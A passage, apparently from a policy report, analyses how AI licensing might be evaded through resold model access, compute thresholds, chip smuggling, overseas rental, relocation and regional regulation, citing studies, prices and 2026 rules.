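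If the allegations are right, resale can help rival developers as well as users. Ordinary customers pay for a network of accounts, a laboratory hides its requests among theirs, and the model it trains may then be released with open weights for anyone to download. Anthropic argues that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Without Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, the laboratories would have had the same reason to copy Claude and could have sent their requests more openly. But the ban unintentionally created a large resale market, and its ordinary users give the laboratories cover.

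### How closely this resembles licensing

Chainalysis describes the resellers as helping customers avoid American export controls, but Anthropic presents its restriction on China as its own decision, made for national security reasons. No licensing authority had refused to license the models on sale. An American developer built the resold model and still runs it, so this is a case of users evading a seller's restrictions rather than developers evading a regulator.

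Most of the customers don't count towards the displacement share either, because they never had lawful access. The foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies that Anthropic cut off in September 2025 are an exception, but nobody has reported how many of them turned to resellers.

Licensing could create a similar market if it allowed a developer to sell a model to some customers but not others. A licence that blocked release would leave resellers with nothing to sell unless someone stole the model. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 tried to divide customers by nationality. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, thought the directive probably would have prevented Chinese distillation of Anthropic's two strongest models, but only because it led the company to cut off all customers. Early access for a few trusted partners should be easier to protect than a public service,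 because the developer has fewer accounts to watch and each partner risks losing its place, but each account would be worth more to a reseller.

China is an unusually good place to resell access because sellers there are largely beyond the reach of American prosecutors and, according to Qian, the Chinese government has little interest in stopping them. Resellers serving American customers from within the United States would face more risk, so a domestic licensing rule would probably lead to less resale than there is in China.

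### Stopping resellers or reducing demand

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue the resellers. A bill that advanced in a House committee in April targets the laboratories. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess attempts to copy American models, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The White House memo went less far, committing the administration mainly to sharing information and developing good practices.

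Uren doubts that the government can dismantle a market that is so profitable and has so many replaceable parts. He thinks penalties for particular companies are more promising, since Alibaba, for example, has American investors and business operations. But the penalties could damage relations between the United States and China, a concern that had already kept the administration from blacklisting DeepSeek.

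AI companies can act without waiting for a new law. Resellers depend partly on free credits and discounts, so a provider can make resale less profitable by restricting these offers. That would also make its models more expensive for some honest new customers. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. This protects against distillation even when the company cannot tell who is behind an account. Cloud companies can also check their customers' identities, but they too cannot tell who is using an account when an approved customer resells access.

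Zhang and colleagues propose giving customers fewer reasons to use resellers. Providers could offer academic discounts and sponsored access where export rules allow, and researchers in restricted countries could work with co-authors elsewhere who use the official service. These measures could draw many of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers away from resellers, but would not satisfy a laboratory that wants to train a competing model.

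## Computing power as a checkpoint for licensing

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and as much electricity as a city uses, and only a few companies can supply chips on that scale. This is the strongest reason to expect AI licensing to push less activity into unregulated channels than drug laws do, since thousands of growers, chemists and smugglers can each supply part of the drug market. The argument applies only to training new models. People who have already downloaded a model's weights would still have them if chips became scarce, and reselling access to Claude takes little more than a batch of accounts and a server.

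### The size and cost of a frontier run

The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By 2025 the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips and billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

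Researchers compare data centers by converting their chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The largest site in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. This estimate is based on figures for Colossus 2 and a Chinese rival in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

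Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but chip prices allow an estimate. American rules have used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of that size would take 69 million chip-hours if training kept the chips 40% busy. In late November 2026, renting one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times. A B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the run would cost roughly $200 million. A developer with fewer chips would pay about the same but wait longer.

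| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Time to complete 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | Under 3 days |

The newest models may use far more computing power. If all of Colossus 2 ran for 100 days, it could perform nearly 4 × 10^27 operations, which would cost about $7.6 billion at the same rental price. That is closer to a ceiling for one site than to a typical budget, because companies also need their chips for experiments and serving customers.

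Computing power is concentrated as well as expensive. Large American cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses Epoch AI's data. A regulator could therefore see most of the world's AI computing power through a few companies, although it would have to pick out the training runs that matter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's data centres at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the total sold.

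### How a compute-based licence would work

A law would set a compute threshold, and any developer planning a larger run would have to apply for permission, as in the *Certified Safe* procedure. The authority would also need ways to find developers that didn't apply. Chip sellers could report large sales, and cloud companies could report customers that rent enough chips to cross the threshold. Both would have to check who the customer is and who owns it. The authority could then compare these reports with the licences it had issued and inspect any site without a matching licence.

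Parts of this system already exist in American export rules. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires exporters to give the Commerce Department lists of intended cloud users who are based, or have parent companies, in China, Russia and six other places. Exporters must also verify customer checks and limits on moving model weights. An earlier rule expected cloud providers to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains.

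Inspectors could find many large sites from the air. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite images. From these they worked out how much heat the buildings could get rid of, and so how much power their computers could use. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips, and estimated 286 megawatts for the other four.

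However, a satellite image cannot show what the chips are computing. An authority would need usage records, visits or informants to distinguish a secret training run from lawful work. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers in the industry, which could help because a large run is hard to hide from the staff who operate it.

The United States came closest to a licence of this kind with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It exempted open-weight models. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies faced almost no limits on chips, most other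 countries faced caps, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy advanced chips at all.

Seven Republican senators objected that the rule would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026, so nobody has seen how developers respond to a compute-based licence. The best evidence comes from chip controls, which try to hold back a whole country instead of individual unlicensed developers.

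### Better algorithms and runs below the threshold

A developer can lawfully avoid a compute-based licence by keeping its training run below the threshold. At first this makes the model somewhat less capable, but the loss shrinks each year as algorithms improve.

Let g be the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability each year. If one developer first reaches the ability with C operations, another can reach it t years later with C/g^t. That falls to a tenth of C when

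t = ln 10 / ln g

At g = 3, this takes about 2.1 years. According to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, Epoch AI has estimated that the efficiency of language-model algorithms doubles every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That rate makes g about 2.8.

| Time for efficiency to double | g | Years until a tenth of the compute is enough | Years until a hundredth is enough |
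|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

On the central estimate, an ability that costs $200 million to train today would cost $20 million in a little over two years and $2 million in four and a half, even if chips got no cheaper. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, so costs could be falling faster than this in 2026. Either way, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that licensing would hold back any given ability for a few years at most.

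*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that efficiency gains also improve the most capable models. It distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford to build a model with a given ability, from a performance effect, in which every developer gets more from the compute it already has. The largest developers can run the same algorithms on far more chips, so they tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

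If the leading developers' training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, it will be about 23 times higher after 2.2 years. By then, when a small developer can reach today's ability with a tenth of today's compute, the leaders will be using about 230 times as much as that developer.

This is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. If attackers use AI to look for software flaws, defenders with much stronger models may find and fix those flaws first. A stronger model in a licensed laboratory helps less against someone whose older model can already explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, unless people used the years before that ability spread to prepare. Pilz and colleagues accept that dangerous abilities will eventually spread, but they expect leading developers to discover them early, which warns governments and gives them time to act. Governments have much less time if another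 well-equipped developer publishes its model's weights, which can happen within months, as the record of open-weight models shows.

The same two trends make the threshold hard to set. To keep covering models of the same ability after three years, a regulator would have to lower its threshold to about a 23rd of the original, which would bring more and more small developers under the law. To cover only the leading developers, it would have to raise the threshold about 69-fold, which would let small developers lawfully train models that once needed a licence.

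### Training after pretraining, and across many sites

Compute thresholds work best for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then improve the model in further stages, often called post-training, and can also let it compute for longer before it answers. A threshold that counts only pretraining would miss the computing power used for both.

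Post-training can need much less hardware than a frontier pretraining run. Huawei has said that a cluster of 1,000 of its Ascend chips post-trained every parameter of DeepSeek's V4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. If these were 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip in 2026, they had about the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100s. Renting that much Nvidia capacity for a month would cost around $1.6 million. A small company could afford that, but it would need a strong model that someone else had already published as a starting point.

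A law could also count the compute used to train the original model, but then anyone who slightly adjusted a large open-weight model would need a licence, including hobbyists and universities. Running a model for longer on each answer is even harder to license, because the model is already in circulation. However, the extra computation costs money for every answer, so it is more practical for a few valuable tasks than for large-scale misuse.

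Developers can also divide one training run between sites. Large companies have good reason to, since a single location may not have enough electricity. Dividing a run requires fast connections and careful engineering, and it does little to hide the run because the developer still has to buy or rent the same number of chips.

Spreading a training run over many small, unconnected owners would make it harder to detect but much less practical. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Howard suggests that volunteers could pool their gaming computers, but if each gaming card did a tenth of an H100's work, matching 100,000 H100s would take a million volunteers, and slow home connections would waste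 much of the cards' computing power. Better methods for training over slow connections would help, but getting enough chips would still be a problem.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power.

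Customs records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely smuggling routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. It also examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and that American officials were already scrutinising.

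The 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China increase the country's computing power by half. They make up only about 3% of the 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is fair as a description of its share of world sales but misleading about its effect on the controls.

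Prosecutors have caught only part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Larger cases have followed, including what Fortune called a $2.5 billion China smuggling scandal. Enforcement also depends on political will. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted officials, and had delayed the listing for months.

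These figures suggest that even scarce, expensive hardware can be hard to control, but they overstate what an unlicensed developer inside the United States could do. Smugglers sold into a large foreign market, where American investigators could not search buildings or seize machines. A developer hiding from a domestic licensing authority would have to get the chips past the sellers' checks, pay the smugglers' markup, and run the chips for weeks without Nvidia's support, in a place where police could seize them.

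### Rented chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of smuggling them, because export rules covered the movement of the hardware and not its use over the internet. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were studying the practice in August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

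Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rented, and cloud providers do not publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, so renting could have mattered about as much as smuggling or more than ten times as much. In November Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces cannot show whether a developer used smuggled chips or rented them legally.

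A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions. The rule still applies to the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Foreign subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. A data centre that starts serving such customers later can also need a licence.

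The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. A cluster of that size would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to rentals far smaller than a frontier training run would need.

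Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a developer assembling 100,000 H100s from sites below the limit would need more than 130 data centres that don't share work. Training a single model across them would be extremely difficult. Customers are more likely to get around the requirement by hiding who owns them, because it depends on what the supplier knows. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

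Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the department's claims about these earlier arrangements could be challenged. The penalty still matters to a data centre that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips, even in a country where American officials cannot inspect it.

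It is too early to measure the rule's effect, but the market began to adjust at once. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November. Weaker Chinese demand could explain part of the fall, but AI companies' share prices were also dropping that month, and other customers may have cut back.

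Controls on training do not stop anyone from running a finished model. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. An authority could stop a developer from training a model on rented chips and later find the same data centre serving that developer's model to other customers.

### What Chinese developers achieved with fewer chips

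China's own chips are the main alternative to smuggling and renting, and they remain scarce. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, probably one of the country's largest AI data centres, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 (3% to 12%). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a 25th of Nvidia's.

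High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips, is one of the main limits on Huawei's output. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Yet 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days. Chip controls can therefore keep Chinese developers well behind the largest American data centres without keeping them below a fixed licensing threshold.

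Z.ai, which has been on the American trade blacklist since January 2025, says it trained its GLM-5 models on roughly 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, with no Nvidia hardware at any stage. The family includes GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that gained users while Claude Fable 5 was unavailable. If Z.ai's account is right, a developer cut off from the leading supplier can still build a model only months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware points out that this would not show Huawei's chips are as good as Nvidia's, because a company can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them.

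Z.ai's next model suggests that this independence has limits. The company wanted to finish training GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.2. A person familiar with the plans told The Business Times that the new restrictions on computing could delay its release until early 2027 or later. If Z.ai had enough Huawei chips for the job, a rule about rented American chips would not delay it. Moonshot expects that the gap between its major releases could double, which suggests that it relies heavily on overseas computing. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and Chinese companies may have an interest in exaggerating the harm from rules they want the United States to drop.

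Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, and other opponents of tighter controls argue that restrictions speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. That would put development further beyond regulators' reach, because American authorities could no longer use chip sales to monitor or limit training in China. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, would increase the American lead in available computing power from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. By 2030 the lead would reach 17-fold if Chinese chip production expanded slowly, but shrink to 5-fold if it expanded quickly.

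## Moving training or release to another country

Chinese companies that rented chips in overseas data centres moved only their computing and kept their staff and offices at home. A developer that wants to avoid a licence can also relocate the whole company, release its model in another country first, or keep the model out of the strict country. Some of these moves cost far more than others, and some may not avoid the licence, depending on how lawmakers define who needs one.

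### Four moves and what they cost

| Move | Main cost to the developer | Licence it could avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Relocating the company | Staff who refuse to move, disruption, distance from investors | One that covers companies based in the country |
| Training abroad | Finding chips and power, obtaining export licences | One tied to the place of training |
| Releasing abroad first | Sales at home until the licence arrives | A release licence, but only until the home launch |
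| Withholding the product | All sales in the strict market | One tied to market access |

Relocating staff is the hardest part of moving abroad, because a laboratory's best researchers can join a nearby competitor instead of emigrating. Moving the training itself can add little cost for a developer that already rents its chips. At November 2026 prices, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $200 million in any country with similar chip rental rates. A developer that owns its data centres, however, would have to find another use for them.

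Developers have few countries to move to, however. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The Gulf states have energy and capital, but their best chips are American. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. If each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, either company could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. But an American developer that trained there would still need the US government to approve further chip shipments.

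If a developer releases a model abroad first, it loses only the sales it would have made at home in the meantime. If it publishes the weights, people at home can download them the same day, so a licence requirement that covers only domestic releases achieves very little. If it runs the model on its own computers instead, it can block users by location, though some will get around the restriction.

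### Place of training or place of sale

Let C again be the cost of compliance, M the extra cost of training abroad, and S the profit from selling in the licensing country. If the licence depends on where training takes place, a developer saves money by training abroad whenever

M < C

If the licence depends on access to the market, the developer owes C wherever it trains. Training abroad saves nothing, and the developer avoids the licence only by giving up the market, which pays when

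S < C

Suppose a licence costs $50 million, training abroad adds $30 million, and sales in the country bring in $400 million of profit. Under the first rule, the developer moves its training abroad and saves $20 million. Under the second, it buys the licence and keeps selling in the country, but a foreign competitor that earns only $20 million there would withdraw its product.

A licence tied to the place of training also puts domestic developers at a disadvantage, since a foreign company can train without one and then sell to the same customers. A market-access licence treats domestic and foreign developers alike. But it does little to restrain a developer that trains abroad and sells only to other countries, or one that publishes weights and has no paying customers to lose. If criminals elsewhere use such a model to attack the licensing country, the licence offers no protection. A government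 worried about both dangers would need both kinds of licence, or an agreement with the countries where training could move.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act depends mainly on market access. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that foreign developers must comply if their systems' results affect people in the EU. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models a company never releases publicly.

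The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, according to European Commission guidelines carried by PPC Land (2025). That is a tenth of the usual American threshold, or about $20 million of computing at the same rental prices. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. Open-source models can be exempt from some of the Act's basic duties but not from the systemic-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

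The EU postponed part of the Act in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The delay mostly helps companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit, whose duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and makers of products such as medical devices, who have until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review, so the delay offered almost nothing to a frontier laboratory choosing where to operate.

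On 2 August the Commission also gained the power to enforce those duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act is milder than a licensing system because developers do not have to wait for permission, but the Commission's power to restrict a model afterwards resembles the power to withdraw a licence.

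China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to licensing. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. They exempt research and other uses that do not serve the public in mainland China, so a developer can train in China for foreign customers without going through this procedure, though other Chinese controls still apply.

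The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the states are an important source of binding rules, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law requires no approval, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so a large laboratory has little reason to move. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and lobbying may therefore also be cheaper than moving.

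| Place | What brings a developer under the rules | Would training elsewhere avoid them? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Offering a model or its results in the EU | No |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | No |
| California | Training a very large model and doing business in the state | Probably not |
| South Korea | Activity that affects Korean users or the Korean market, even from abroad | No |
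| Japan | A 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no fines | There is little to avoid |
| Singapore | Mainly voluntary guidance on AI | There is little to avoid |
| United Arab Emirates | No general AI law at the start of 2026, but conditions on American chips | The chip conditions apply only there |

Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are more permissive places to develop AI models. But a developer that trained its model in one of them and sold it in Europe would have the same duties under European law as a developer in Paris.

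### Models withheld from Europe

The best evidence on withholding comes from Europe, where American companies have repeatedly launched products late or not at all. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and its chatbots had reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Google's AI Overviews, which put AI-written answers above search results, arrived nine months late and at first in only eight member states. Because Llama 4 had open weights, Europeans could still obtain copies elsewhere.

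Companies delay or withhold releases less often than these well-known cases suggest. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU. The world's top-ranked model reached the EU late only once, when the Claude 3 Opus web app arrived 71 days late, though developers could use the model through its API from the first day.

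GovAI attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data-protection law and its limits on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and were not yet enforceable. Britain and the EU have similar data-protection laws. The gap between them probably reflects the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI, and the resulting uncertainty may have mattered as much as the rules.

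The researchers inferred these causes from public sources, and companies have a reason to blame regulators. Many European policymakers suspect American firms delay launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, while the companies say they are only being prudent. Delays also became rarer, and between January and May 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

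By then American security policy may have become the larger obstacle. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Claude Fable 5 worldwide because of an American order, not a European one. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU waited three months for access to the company's most powerful model.

None of this required a developer to move. Some products reached European customers late, and some of those customers looked for a way round the restriction. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), Europeans were increasingly using virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, to reach tools such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, but the commentary gave no figures.

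### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy provided a cleaner test on 31 March 2023, when its data-protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To see whether the ban affected output, they compared Italians' activity in the four working days before and after the ban with that of users in Austria, France and Spain.

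Overall, the chance that an Italian user produced any code on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, from an average of 23%. That change is too small to distinguish from zero. The rate at which users closed "issues", the reported bugs and tasks on a project, fell by 0.45 percentage points, or about a third of the average.

Newer users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became slightly more productive. They were about 8% more likely to produce code, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving inexperienced programmers faulty code that they struggled to correct. AI models write far better code in 2026, so a similar ban would now probably reduce programmers' productivity much more and give them a stronger reason to evade it.

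*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier and smaller version of the study that has since been replaced, gave a more dramatic result. It found that, in a sample of about 8,000 users, Italians published roughly half as many new software releases in the first two working days, then recovered. But the fall was clear on only one of four measures of activity, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation.

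Both versions found that Italians quickly looked for ways round the ban. Google searches for VPNs jumped, as did use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not get daily figures for VPN use, so they could not tell how many people reached ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, and programmers could still legally use GitHub's AI assistant.

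Users evaded the ban for a few weeks, but OpenAI complied in order to keep the Italian market. It met the regulator's conditions before a deadline of 30 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, as Fortune (2023) reported.

### Threats to leave and actual departures

Developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill stricter than SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested.

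There seems to be no clear case of a frontier laboratory moving its headquarters or training abroad to escape AI regulation. The closest is probably Manus, which makes AI agents and moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. American limits on investment in Chinese AI gave it a reason to move, as did access to foreign customers. But Manus built its product largely on other companies' models, so it had no large training runs to move. Moving also did not put it entirely beyond China's reach. When Meta agreed to buy the company, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

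The lack of cases is weak evidence, because no country has yet imposed a strict licence on frontier training. Environmental regulation has a much longer record. The "pollution haven" hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules push polluting industries into countries with lax ones. In 1995 the economists Jaffe, Peterson, Portney and Stavins reviewed the American evidence and found little sign that such rules had greatly harmed manufacturers' competitiveness.

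Later studies with better data did find an effect. Levinson and Taylor (2008) examined US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the rise in costs accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade. Hanna (2010) found that the US Clean Air Act led the multinational companies it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These companies did not favour developing countries, although the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts that they would.

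Companies respond to strict rules mostly by putting some of their next investment elsewhere. These studies measured trade and investment, so they don't show what share of threats to move companies carry out. They do suggest that a regulator should watch where laboratories build their next data centres, because headquarters are likely to move last, if they move at all.

One reason for the modest effect is that pollution control is a small share of most industries' costs. A $5 million licensing procedure would likewise add only 2.5% to the cost of a $200 million training run, though a long delay could cost far more. Another reason, which may not apply to AI, is that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tend to be the hardest to move (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005). A cement works has to be near its limestone and its customers, but a developer can send a training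 run to any suitable data centre with spare chips. If lawmakers tied a licence to the place of training, AI developers could move more readily than polluters did.

### National programmes and the pull of a single standard

Strict rules can also lead other governments to build up rival developers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Satellite manufacturers who designed their products without American parts reacted to a similar risk.

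The withdrawal of Fable 5 prompted the same reaction. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and the founder of Upstage, a Korean start-up, called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible, as Gordon reported. Japan, by contrast, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would only have replaced one American supplier with another.

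Austria went furthest. In June 2026 it urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic inside the bloc, according to *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (The News International, 2026) reported that Austria made the proposal in a letter to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Anthropic did not move. If it had, it would still have needed American chips, and perhaps an American licence to take its model weights abroad.

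National programmes will struggle to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, so a budget that matches the leaders' today would have to be 8 to 43 times as large in three years to keep up. They think most countries can realistically run models on their own computers and control their own data, but not train models at the leaders' pace. In the near term, governments are more likely to adopt open-weight models instead.

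Large markets give companies a reason to comply with strict rules rather than avoid them. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest major market's rules everywhere than to maintain several versions of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on privacy and product standards. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a scenario in which reputation and the need for market access gradually lead open-model developers to release models more responsibly.

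How far this goes depends on how easily a company can offer different versions of its product in different markets. It can easily switch off a search feature in Europe, as Google's late launches showed, but it can't cheaply train a second frontier model for one market. Rules about how developers train and test a model should therefore spread further than rules about features. GovAI's finding of no delays in early 2026 fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that companies had little to fear before enforcement began in August.

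### What agreement among a few countries would change

A small group of countries could make training abroad much harder. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. South Korean companies supply most of the advanced memory. If these countries required the same licence and made it a condition of chip sales, a developer that moved its training would face the same requirement in almost any data centre with modern chips. In the notation above, M would rise sharply and C would apply in more places.

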